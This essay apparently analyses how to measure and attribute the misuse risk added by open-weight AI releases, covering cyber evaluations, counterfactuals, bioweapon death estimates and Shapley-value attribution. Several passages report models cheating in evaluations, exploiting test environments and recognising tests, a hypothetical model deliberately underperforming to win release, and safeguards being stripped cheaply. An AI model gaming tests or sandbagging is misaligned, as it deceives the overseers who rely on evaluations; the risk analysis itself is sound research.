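GLM-5.3 changed the record of cyber capabilities most. On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, a closed model, to trusted defenders in April because of its hacking ability. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models.

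*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports results from Anthropic's tests. GLM-5.3 produced a complete ExploitBench attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. In a second test, with 100 tasks involving open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of cases, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 in none. In a separate trial, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that read files from a visitor's computer. This took less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. The adversary in the gpt-oss study had a far larger budget, though it also covered training to improve the model's skills.

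Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an obvious interest in the result, but other assessors found much the same. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's separate finding, from 17 September, that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular ran 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, though the leading closed models did better. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

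DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 did not raise the maximum again. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) compares it with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas tested, its dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open model and the best closed one. It can help people find and exploit software flaws but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on selected tests and might help users troubleshoot laboratory work.

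DeepSeek paid for the assessment but could not revise or veto it. A bigger limitation is that Concordia AI tested the model only through an API. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when its testers tried to bypass the safeguards, but API testing can't measure what further training would add to the model's capabilities. The entry is better read as a lower bound on worst-case capability than as equivalent to the gpt-oss figures.

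### The gap between open and closed models

Assessors often express an open model's capability as the number of months it lags behind closed models. AISI put the lag in cyber at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The low end comes from short tasks that test particular skills, and the high end from simulated networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. CAISI's comparisons for GLM-5.2 imply a lag of about 4 months in cyber and 6 months overall. Zhang cites an older estimate from the research institute Epoch AI, which put the lag for models in general at 6 months to a year.

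Risk can rise even when the lag between closed and open models stays constant. If closed models improve sharply in April and open models follow in August, the lag is still four months, but the highest capability available in an open model has risen by the full size of the improvement. AISI had cautioned that its result could not predict whether open models would reproduce the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed in April 2026. GLM-5.3 came close to reproducing Mythos Preview's gains on the exploit tests within about five months.

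Open models had not fully caught up with closed ones in October, when all eight leading models on Artificial Analysis's general leaderboard were closed, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). But this lag is less useful for an account of cumulative risk than for estimating how long defenders have to prepare and what people could have done with closed models instead.

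### When scores stop being comparable

A test becomes less useful for measuring progress once the best models solve nearly all of it. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* describes the previous generation of cyber tests as saturated and names two replacements. According to Anthropic, ExploitGym uses 898 flaws that developers have since patched and follows an earlier test called CyberGym. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 was scoring 84.5% on CyberGym by August 2026, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

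Scores form a continuous series only if the tests stay the same. The gpt-oss study used hacking puzzles and its own simulated networks, while the 2026 assessments rely heavily on ExploitBench and The Last Ones. The difference between a 2025 score and a 2026 score would therefore be meaningless.

Results from the same test can be scored in incompatible ways. Kimi K3's 32% includes credit for intermediate stages of an attack, such as making the program crash. GLM-5.3's score of about 12%, or 50 successes in 410 attempts, includes only complete attacks. Someone who entered both under "ExploitBench" would conclude that GLM-5.3 was much weaker than Kimi K3, although Kimi K3 had no complete attacks. The figures for closed models also differ by source. UK AISI and CAISI report 20 successes on 41 flaws for the best models, while Anthropic's count for Mythos Preview is equivalent to fewer than 6 on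 41. The government institutes may have tested newer models, or the set-ups may have differed.

This problem is easier to fix for open-weight models than for closed ones. An evaluator can still download gpt-oss and run it on today's tests, whereas a company may have retired a closed model from the same month. Each time the tests change, the evaluator should retest the releases that set earlier maximums. It also helps to keep some old tasks, as AISI does by using a fixed subset of 70 of its 96 short tasks for historical comparisons. Only eight of the 70 are at expert level, however, so this subset will eventually saturate too.

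CAISI also uses a statistical method that places models and tasks on a common scale, which lets it compare models if their tests overlap. On this scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has odds of 1 to 4. Another 400 points would raise them to 10 to 4, or about 71%. The same gain would raise a model at 90% to only about 99%. The scale therefore shows progress near the top of a test more clearly than percentages do. It can't replace missing data, so Kimi K3's estimate, which came from ExploitBench alone, was more uncertain than the others.

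Models can also get correct answers by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular caught the model breaking instructions in evaluations separate from its multi-stage attack scenarios. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model had some tendency to search for answers or exploit flaws in the test environment, and often showed signs of recognising some well-known tests. Cheating inflates a capability score, while a model that recognises a test may behave more safely than usual. The record should therefore include the evaluation logs, or at least a note that someone checked them.

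### Small steps or large jumps

The table lists the cyber results roughly in order of release. The last column matters as much as the scores because the assessors put very different amounts of effort into finding each model's limits.

| Release | Weights public | Cyber result | Search for worst-case capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | No simulated network completed without hints | Refusals removed, then further cyber training |
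| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 24% on ExploitBench, step 11 of 32 | No special effort to maximise performance |
| Kimi K3 | Planned by 27 July 2026 | 32% on ExploitBench with no complete attacks, step 17 of 32 | A small set of preliminary tests |
| Inkling | By 31 July 2026 | In line with other open models | Fine-tuning study and outside testing |
| GLM-5.3 | Planned for late August 2026 | Complete ExploitBench attacks in 50 of 410 attempts | Simple attempts to bypass safeguards |
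| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 2026 | Below the best open model | Attempts to bypass safeguards through an API |

The cyber capabilities of open-weight models have increased greatly since August 2025, and a few releases account for most of the recorded increase. Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 did not raise the maximum capability. Kimi K3 was a moderate step beyond GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 was a jump from no complete attacks to roughly the level of a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. These changes are less even than the four equal steps from A to D. A per-release limit might stop a jump like GLM-5.3's.

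Gaps in the record may exaggerate the jumps. The table lists no releases between August 2025 and June 2026, though developers published other strong open models in that period, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in December and Kimi K2.5 in January. Retesting them might show that one apparent jump was several smaller ones. Counting only complete attacks can also exaggerate jumps, because a model can improve steadily at every stage of an attack and still score zero until it can complete the last one.

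The evidence on biology doesn't settle the question. The gpt-oss study found a small advance, Thinking Machines found Inkling in line with other open models, and Concordia AI found DeepSeek's model below the best open model but above some human baselines. Because these results come from different tests, they can't be combined to track change across releases. AISI's study of the gap between open and closed models and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber. Running the 2025 biology tests on the strongest open models of 2026, with the same further training, would fill the most important gap in the record.

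### From capability to expected harm

A test score measures what a model can do, while a cumulative account is supposed to count harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to connect the two for nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each one, they calculated expected yearly losses by multiplying four factors:

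Expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

They first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using data on past incidents and expert review. Then they estimated how each factor would change if attackers had full access to an AI system with a given level of skill. They defined that level by the hardest task the system could solve on one of two tests: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

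An attack fails if any essential step fails, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of success at each step. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The attack succeeds about 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, it succeeds about 59% of the time. A modest improvement at every step can therefore nearly double the number of successful attacks.

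Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave ranges, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. The researchers then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to get a distribution of losses for each scenario.

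With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and losses from phishing by amateurs rose most. Losses rose significantly further when the researchers assumed an AI system that could solve every task on both tests. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, losses fell with 2025 AI. The simulated experts' explanation was that unreliable tools might hinder a skilled attacker, and small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large overall effect. The decrease may be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data supported, which lowered the averages.

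The size of the increase is very uncertain. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities of success but not about the number of attackers, their attempts or the damage. The totals for the other eight scenarios may be too low because only simulated experts estimated them. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

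They also used Shapley values to calculate how much each of the four factors contributed to the change. This method switches the factors one at a time from their values without AI to their values with AI, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order. Because the factors multiply, the researchers worked with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and make each factor's effect the same in every order.

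For example, suppose AI leaves the number of attempts per attacker unchanged but multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, their success rate by 2 and the damage per successful attack by 1.2. Losses are then multiplied by 3.6. The logarithms of the three multipliers are about 0.41, 0.69 and 0.18, so the number of attackers accounts for 32% of the increase, the success rate for 54% and damage for 14%. In the actual results, no factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure. Dividing the increase among releases requires a separate calculation.

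To add such a model's estimates to the record, an evaluator would look up the expected loss at each new open maximum and subtract the loss at the previous one. Expected harm could rise much more unevenly than test scores. The simulated experts often described bottlenecks, where AI helps little until it can do one difficult task and then helps a great deal. If building a complete attack is such a bottleneck, GLM-5.3 added much more expected harm than Kimi K3 did, even if their underlying skills were closer. But the risk model's estimates are tied to Cybench and BountyBench, so experts would have to redo them for ExploitBench before anyone could calculate the difference. The evaluator would also have to separate out the losses that closed models would cause anyway.

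The formula also suggests recording how much each model costs to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated from advertised prices that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A cheap model that leaves the maximum unchanged could still increase the number of attackers or attempts. How much harm that causes depends on whether money is the main thing limiting attackers. The simulated experts' answers suggest that for repeated attempts, detection and infrastructure are often bigger obstacles than money.

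## Estimating risk in a world without open releases

Some of the harm that people do with open models would have happened without them. A criminal who couldn't download GLM-5.3 might have tricked a closed model into helping, or paid a human hacker. To find out how much risk open releases added, an evaluator has to estimate the risk in a world without them, which nobody can observe, and subtract it from the actual risk.

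### Three counterfactuals

People who disagree about the answer are often imagining different worlds. The table lists three, with figures for the running example.

| Counterfactual | What differs from the actual world | Risk attributed | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody releases | No developer published the weights of A, B, C or D | 12 | A law or agreement that would bind all developers |
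| One developer abstains | D's developer keeps its weights private while others carry on | 0.6, if a rival would probably publish an equal model | That developer's own choice |
| Technology stays frozen | AI and all other technology remain as they were in 2023 | 16 | How much to spend on defences overall |

A general ban would also stop a developer's rivals, so it is a mistake for the developer to oppose one on the grounds that a rival would release an equal model anyway. That argument is fair when the developer is deciding whether to release its own model. A campaigner makes the opposite mistake by telling D's developer that withholding D would remove 12 units of risk.

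A national law needs a separate comparison because it binds only some developers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) states that most of the capable open models are Chinese. A US law that stopped only American developers from publishing weights would therefore remove much less than 12.

Some harms count only in the frozen-technology comparison. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) says his main worry is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether those models have open weights, so this harm cancels out of the no-open-release comparison.

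### Building the no-open-release world

The evaluator first specifies the harm, the period and the rules of the imagined world. It is easy to forget to specify whether the developers of A to D would still sell access to their models. If they would, a hosted version of D adds some risk even in the world without open releases.

The next step is to list what attackers would still have. Closed models are the obvious substitute because their safeguards are imperfect. Tse and colleagues note that customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service can override its guardrails. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports very large variation in how models refuse dangerous biology requests, with the strongest guardrails in a handful of capable closed models. Attackers can choose among models, so the estimate should be based on the most permissive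 closed model that is capable enough for the crime.

Attackers might also get hold of stolen or leaked weights. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's attempt to restrict who could use LLaMA 1 in March 2023 as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce. The Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal security standards for model weights. A leaked model is as available as an open one, so the evaluator can multiply the chance of a leak by the harm of an open release. If a leak has a 1 in 12 chance of happening each year and would add 12 units of harm, it contributes 1 unit to the yearly estimate.

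Search engines and published research would also remain available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* observes that studies of biological and cyber misuse typically compare a model with internet searches. This comparison leaves out closed models, so it overstates how much the tested model adds when a closed model could have given attackers the same help.

Human expertise is the oldest route to causing harm without an open model. Righetti (2025), in the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites one assessment that highly skilled individuals already have a 55–75% chance of successfully making a virus capable of causing a pandemic, while novices have a 0–5% chance. An open model therefore adds most to the chances of people with little training.

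The evaluator then asks where people who misuse open models would go instead. These invented figures split the 20 units of actual risk and the 8 units of the no-open-release world by route:

| Route | Actual world | No open releases |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | 15 | 0 |
| Closed models | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Stolen or leaked weights | 0 | 1 |
| Search engines and published research | 1.5 | 2 |
| Human experts | 1 | 1.5 |
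| Total | 20 | 8 |

Misuse through open models accounts for 15 units, but 3 of them would still occur through other routes without open releases, so open release adds 12. Counting only the incidents that involve open models would give 15. Real attacks often combine several routes, so the evaluator should assign each attack to a single route to avoid counting it twice.

How much misuse would continue without open releases depends on the crime. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline with little risk of detection. Closed models are a poor substitute for these offenders. State hackers have more alternatives. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their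 attacks after they began handing routine tasks to AI. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show how many attacks the same groups would have made with a closed model or more staff.

The last step is the subtraction, which goes wrong if the two worlds rest on different assumptions. Righetti's model of attacks by lone individuals shows why. It multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with a given level of training
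- the share of them who could make a dangerous virus
- their chance of getting past security measures
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the deaths if it does

With today's tools, the model gives an estimate of 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000. With AI that can coach people through laboratory work and attack planning, the estimate rises to 14,000, with a range from 1,200 to 305,000.

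Subtracting opposite ends of these ranges gives anything from about 34,000 fewer deaths to 305,000 more. The apparent reduction in deaths is an error, because the calculation pairs a world where epidemics are very deadly with one where they are mild. A better method is to draw one value for each assumption the two worlds share, calculate both totals, subtract, and repeat thousands of times.

### When one developer abstains

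Suppose D's developer decides not to publish. There is a 0.8 probability that a rival publishes an equal model and the total risk still rises from 17 to 20, and a 0.2 probability that nobody does and it stays at 17. The expected total is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 17 = 19.4, so abstaining lowers the expected risk by 0.6 units. In general, if p is the probability of an equal replacement and m is the risk the release adds, abstaining lowers the expected risk by (1 − p) × m, which here is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

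The series still adds 12 units. If all four developers faced the same odds when they decided, each could truthfully say that its choice added 0.6. Their figures would sum to 2.4, leaving 9.6 units not attributed to any developer.

The result is very sensitive to p. Abstaining removes 1.5 units when p is 0.5 and 0.15 units when p is 0.95. Developers have an incentive to cite rivals and estimate p high, so an outsider should check their estimate.

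The frequency of open releases gives some support for a high probability. Hedlin lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as capable open models, and Casper says that a powerful new one has arrived every few weeks since January 2025. But a rival model with similar general capabilities may be weaker in the area that matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 had weaker cyber capabilities than GLM-5.3. In October 2026, Moonshot AI said it had reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The probability that someone else would soon have released a model that matched GLM-5.3 at hacking may therefore be well below 0.8.

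If the rival's model is weaker and would reach only 11, abstaining removes 1 unit when the rival publishes and 3 units when it doesn't, so the expected reduction is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 units.

Abstaining can also reduce risk by delaying the arrival of an equal model. Suppose the rival's model, if published, would arrive six months later. Over the first year, abstaining avoids half of the 3 units of risk if the rival publishes and all 3 if it doesn't. The expected reduction is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 units, three times the estimate without the delay.

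### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025) is the best-known attempt to quantify risk relative to a world without open releases. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. He compares this with a world where no models that capable are open and the closed ones have high-quality safeguards against helping with bioweapons.

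Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. He stresses that the figure depends heavily on how many competent bioterrorists there are, and that a few well-publicised attacks could inspire more.

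At $1 million to $10 million per life, the loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Open weights would have to raise GDP by around 0.1% to 1%, compared with a closed release of the same model, to offset that loss. Greenblatt doubts they would, and concludes that such releases do more harm than good unless they also reduce some larger risk.

He thinks they probably do. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain models and study their internal workings, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI risks at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion of 8 billion people. A year of open access would make up for 100,000 deaths if it cut expected deaths by one part in 16,000.

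The effect needed to offset the harm is too small to measure, and an equally small effect in the other direction would double the harm. Greenblatt notes that open weights could also speed up research that makes AI more powerful, which he considers probably bad. His conclusion therefore depends on a judgement about the direction of the effect, which can't currently be determined from data.

He does not recommend releasing such models, and calls it an aggressive act for a company to do so on its own authority. But he thinks people mainly worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against these releases. His view would change if models could speed up algorithmic progress in AI by about 1.5 times, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. The benefits of release would also shrink if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

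Readers challenged the size of the research benefit. One commenter found little sign that safety researchers used the full DeepSeek R1 or V3 weights rather than much smaller models with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could publish small models, keep the largest closed and preserve most of the benefit. Someone replied that researchers do use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and predicted that they would move to bigger ones as tools improved. Another objection was that a dangerous model might deliberately do badly on its developer's tests, be released openly as a result, and then spread beyond anyone's control. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths, mostly from bioterrorism, doesn't cover that scenario.

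### Rival estimates

The estimates in the table use different comparisons, and only Greenblatt's isolates open weights.

| Estimate | Worlds compared | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Open models that help amateurs, against none and well-guarded closed models | About 100,000 deaths added |
| Righetti | AI that coaches laboratory work and attack planning, against today's tools | About 12,000 deaths added |
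| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | About 6,000 deaths added |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that lets half of non-experts make influenza, with and without a package of protections | 1.25% chance of a large epidemic without protections, 0.4% with them |

In Righetti's scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because people with less training are less likely to try in the model.

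Greenblatt's figure is about eight times Righetti's, mainly because Greenblatt assumes a deadlier event. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, a twelfth of Greenblatt's COVID figure. Righetti also covers only lone individuals and very small groups. If AI could help discover new dangerous viruses as well, his estimate would rise to about 50,000 deaths a year.

An open model resembles Righetti's case without mitigations, since users can remove its safeguards. To isolate the effect of openness, an evaluator would subtract the harm the same model would cause as a closed service. If closed safeguards denied useful help to 90% of would-be attackers, the closed model would still add roughly 1,200 deaths and openness would account for 10,800. If they stopped only half, openness would account for 6,000. Greenblatt's assumption of high-quality safeguards therefore raises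 the share of harm he attributes to open weights.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closer to modelling a closed world. It asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters to estimate the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The protections in the table combine closed weights, measures against jailbreaking and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. The experts' median forecast fell by 0.85 percentage points with all three, but the survey didn't report how much of that came from closing the weights. Screening would also stop some people who use open models.

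How many lives those 0.85 points represent depends heavily on the severity of an epidemic. The package saves about 21,000 lives a year using Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, and 255,000 using Greenblatt's figure of 30 million.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers AI that lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. In a pilot survey, the median estimate of the probability that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if that ability became widely available. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Open release is one way such an ability could spread, but the survey did not compare it with others.

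Such estimates may be too high if they assume that current policy will continue. In a more recent Astral Codex Ten post, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander notes that the median bioterrorist attack by a non-state group kills nobody, and he expects AI to double attackers' effectiveness before it multiplies it by a thousand. He argues that governments would ban open weights after the first small attacks, so the worst years in the forecasts would never arrive. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban would also come too late to contain models already published.

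### Effects beyond misuse

Removing open models from the imagined world would also change what closed developers build and charge. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a market in which an established developer limits its openness to keep a competitor out. If a regulator requires more openness, the competitor enters and fees later fall. Total welfare can rise or fall, partly because entry is costly. Without open competitors, higher prices might deter some attackers along with many legitimate users.

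Closed developers' safeguards would matter more too. SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are available. Without such models, closed developers would have more reason to invest in safeguards and attackers more reason to look for ways around them, so the evaluator can't assume that closed models would be misused at today's rate.

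Open models help defenders in ways that statistics on attacks can easily miss. In July 2026 Hugging Face was investigating a break-in that *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes as a fully autonomous cyberattack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), closed models refused to analyse the attackers' commands because their guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Giving vetted defenders better access to closed models could provide some of the same benefit, so the time saved may not all be due to open weights.

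Open weights also help science, since researchers can repeat earlier experiments on them. Kapoor and colleagues caution that some research also needs the training data, which developers often keep private.

Open releases can spread power or concentrate it. Alexander argues that only open weights make an AI truly its user's property. The *International AI Safety Report* predicts that open release will increase competition among companies that build applications, but finds the effect on competition among model developers uncertain. Giving away a popular model can make a company's tools the industry standard, as happened with Meta's Llama.

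### Counting the benefits and reporting a range

Some benefits of open releases reduce the same harm being measured. If defenders use open models to stop attacks, those attacks are already missing from the 20 units of actual risk, so subtracting them again would count the benefit twice. The evaluator should estimate how much weaker defences would be in a world without open releases, and raise the 8 units of risk estimated for that world accordingly. Other benefits, such as safety research that lowers the risk of AI takeover, should be listed separately, with an explicit rate for weighing them against the measured harm.

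Economic benefits are particularly hard to quantify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of the economic impact of advanced open models, so it cited related figures, including an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2% to national GDPs. If open weights contributed a twentieth as much, or about 0.1%, they would reach the bottom of the range Greenblatt thought necessary to offset the deaths. But open-source software has had decades to spread, and many users of open models would get much of the same value from closed ones.

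In the running example, a report might look like this:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the actual world | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Risk with no open releases | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Misuse risk added by the series | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Effect on other risks | −11 | −4 | +2 |
| Net change in risk | −2 | 8 | 16 |

The low column assumes weak safeguards on closed models and very valuable safety research, which together make the series slightly beneficial. The high column assumes strong safeguards on closed models, and that open weights speed up dangerous AI development more than they make it safer. Each outer column combines several assumptions that favour the same answer, so the two are best labelled scenarios. A simulation could give a 90% range instead, but the evaluator would have to assign probabilities to the assumptions.

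The report should show which assumptions widen the range. In Righetti's survey, low and high answers differed about tenfold for the number of capable attackers, a hundredfold for the chance of an epidemic and a thousandfold for expected deaths. More precise data on how many people have biology degrees would therefore narrow the final range very little.

Misuse risk and net risk should be listed separately because they inform different decisions. A government deciding whether to allow open releases needs the net figure. If it is preparing hospitals and networks for attacks, it needs the misuse figure of 12, since attacks will happen even if safety research lowers some other risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the balance depends on decision-makers' tolerance for risk, even for models too weak to be dangerous.

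An assessment should measure benefits against the same counterfactual as harms. If small open models already supply most of what safety researchers need, D adds little to that research, even though the whole series adds a lot. D's developer can't weigh the benefits of all four releases against only the 0.6 units that its own choice adds.

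## Dividing the total among the releases

Releases A, B, C and D together add 12 units of misuse risk, according to the central estimate. An evaluator has to divide that total to share the cost of new defences among the four developers, or to judge how much each one contributed to the risk. D's share ranges from 3 units to all 12, depending on which of four common methods the evaluator uses.

The methods use the same function, v(S), which is the risk that a set of releases, S, would add to the no-open-release world if they were the only open releases. With no releases, v is 0. In the running example, the most dangerous available model determines the total, so v(S) is the highest risk level in the set. It is 9 for A and C together, and 12 for any set that includes D.

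### Four divisions of 12 units

In-order attribution assigns each release the increase in total risk when it appeared. Each release raised the total by 3, so each release's share is 3.

Leave-one-out attribution assigns each release the amount by which total risk would fall if that release alone were removed from the finished series. Removing D would lower the total from 12 to 9, so D gets 3. Removing only A, B or C would leave the total at 12, so each gets zero, and the remaining 9 units are not attributed to any release.

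Standalone attribution assigns each release the risk it would create as the only open release. The amounts are 3, 6, 9 and 12, which sum to 30 because the method counts the first 3 units of risk for all four releases, the next 3 for three of them, and so on.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is the risk a release adds, averaged over every order in which the releases could have appeared. Four releases have 24 possible orders. Release A adds 3 if it comes first and nothing if any other model precedes it. It comes first in a quarter of the orders, so its share is 0.75.

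| Method | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-order | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Standalone | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 1.75 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 12 |

The general formula for the Shapley value of release i, in a series of n releases, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of releases in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the risk that i adds to S. For C, the first bracket is 1/4 for the empty set, 1/12 for each set of one or two other releases, and 1/4 for the set of all three. C adds 9 to the empty set, 6 to A, 3 to B, 3 to A and B together, and nothing to any set that contains D. Its share is therefore 9/4 + (6 + 3 + 3)/12 = 3.25.

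Mathematicians usually justify the formula by listing properties that a fair division should have and proving that no other method has them all. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the standard four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two releases that add the same risk to every set have equal shares.
- Nullity: a release that adds nothing to any set has a share of zero.
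- Linearity: if the total is the sum of two separate risks, a release's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each.

Linearity is useful when a record scores biology and cyber separately, because the evaluator can divide each risk among the releases and then add the results. In-order attribution fails symmetry. If two developers publish identical models a week apart, it attributes all of the risk the models add to the first release and none to the second. Leave-one-out and standalone attribution both fail efficiency, because their shares sum to 3 and 30 instead of the total.

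### The airport game

The running example has the same structure as the problem of dividing a runway's cost among the aircraft that use it. The runway must be long enough for the largest aircraft, and smaller aircraft need nothing more. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) showed that the Shapley value is easy to calculate whenever the cost of serving a group equals the cost of serving its largest member. The paper's expression also matched a rule that others had already proposed for setting landing charges.

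The rule splits the runway into sections and divides the cost of each section equally among the aircraft that need it. Applied to risk, it works like this:

| Step in risk | Releases that reach it | Charge to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | A, B, C, D | 0.75 |
| 3 to 6 | B, C, D | 1 |
| 6 to 9 | C, D | 1.5 |
| 9 to 12 | D | 3 |

The charges for each release again add up to 0.75, 1.75, 3.25 and 6.25. For a series of any length, the evaluator sorts the releases by risk level and divides each step by the number of releases at or above it, without needing to list the possible orders.

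*Airport Problems* (2014), a survey of this type of problem, adds the requirement that everyone pay something but nobody pay more than they would alone. In-order attribution and the Shapley value both meet this requirement in the running example, so it doesn't settle the choice between them. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* lists properties that a division of runway costs should have, and only the Shapley value has all of them. These arguments apply to open-weight models only as far as the runway comparison holds, which depends on how risks combine.

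### How risks combine

The highest-level rule for v(S) depends on the three conditions that Williams and colleagues set for misuse risk: awareness, easy switching and no benefit from combining models.

The assumptions that attackers know about every model and can switch freely between them can also fail. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may use a well-known model that is less capable than the best one, and that models differ in how much computing power they need. Suppose a quarter of attackers have never heard of D or can't afford to run it, so they use C. The total is then 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 9 = 11.25. Without C, those attackers would use B and the total would be 10.5, so C's leave-one-out charge is now 0.75 instead of zero.

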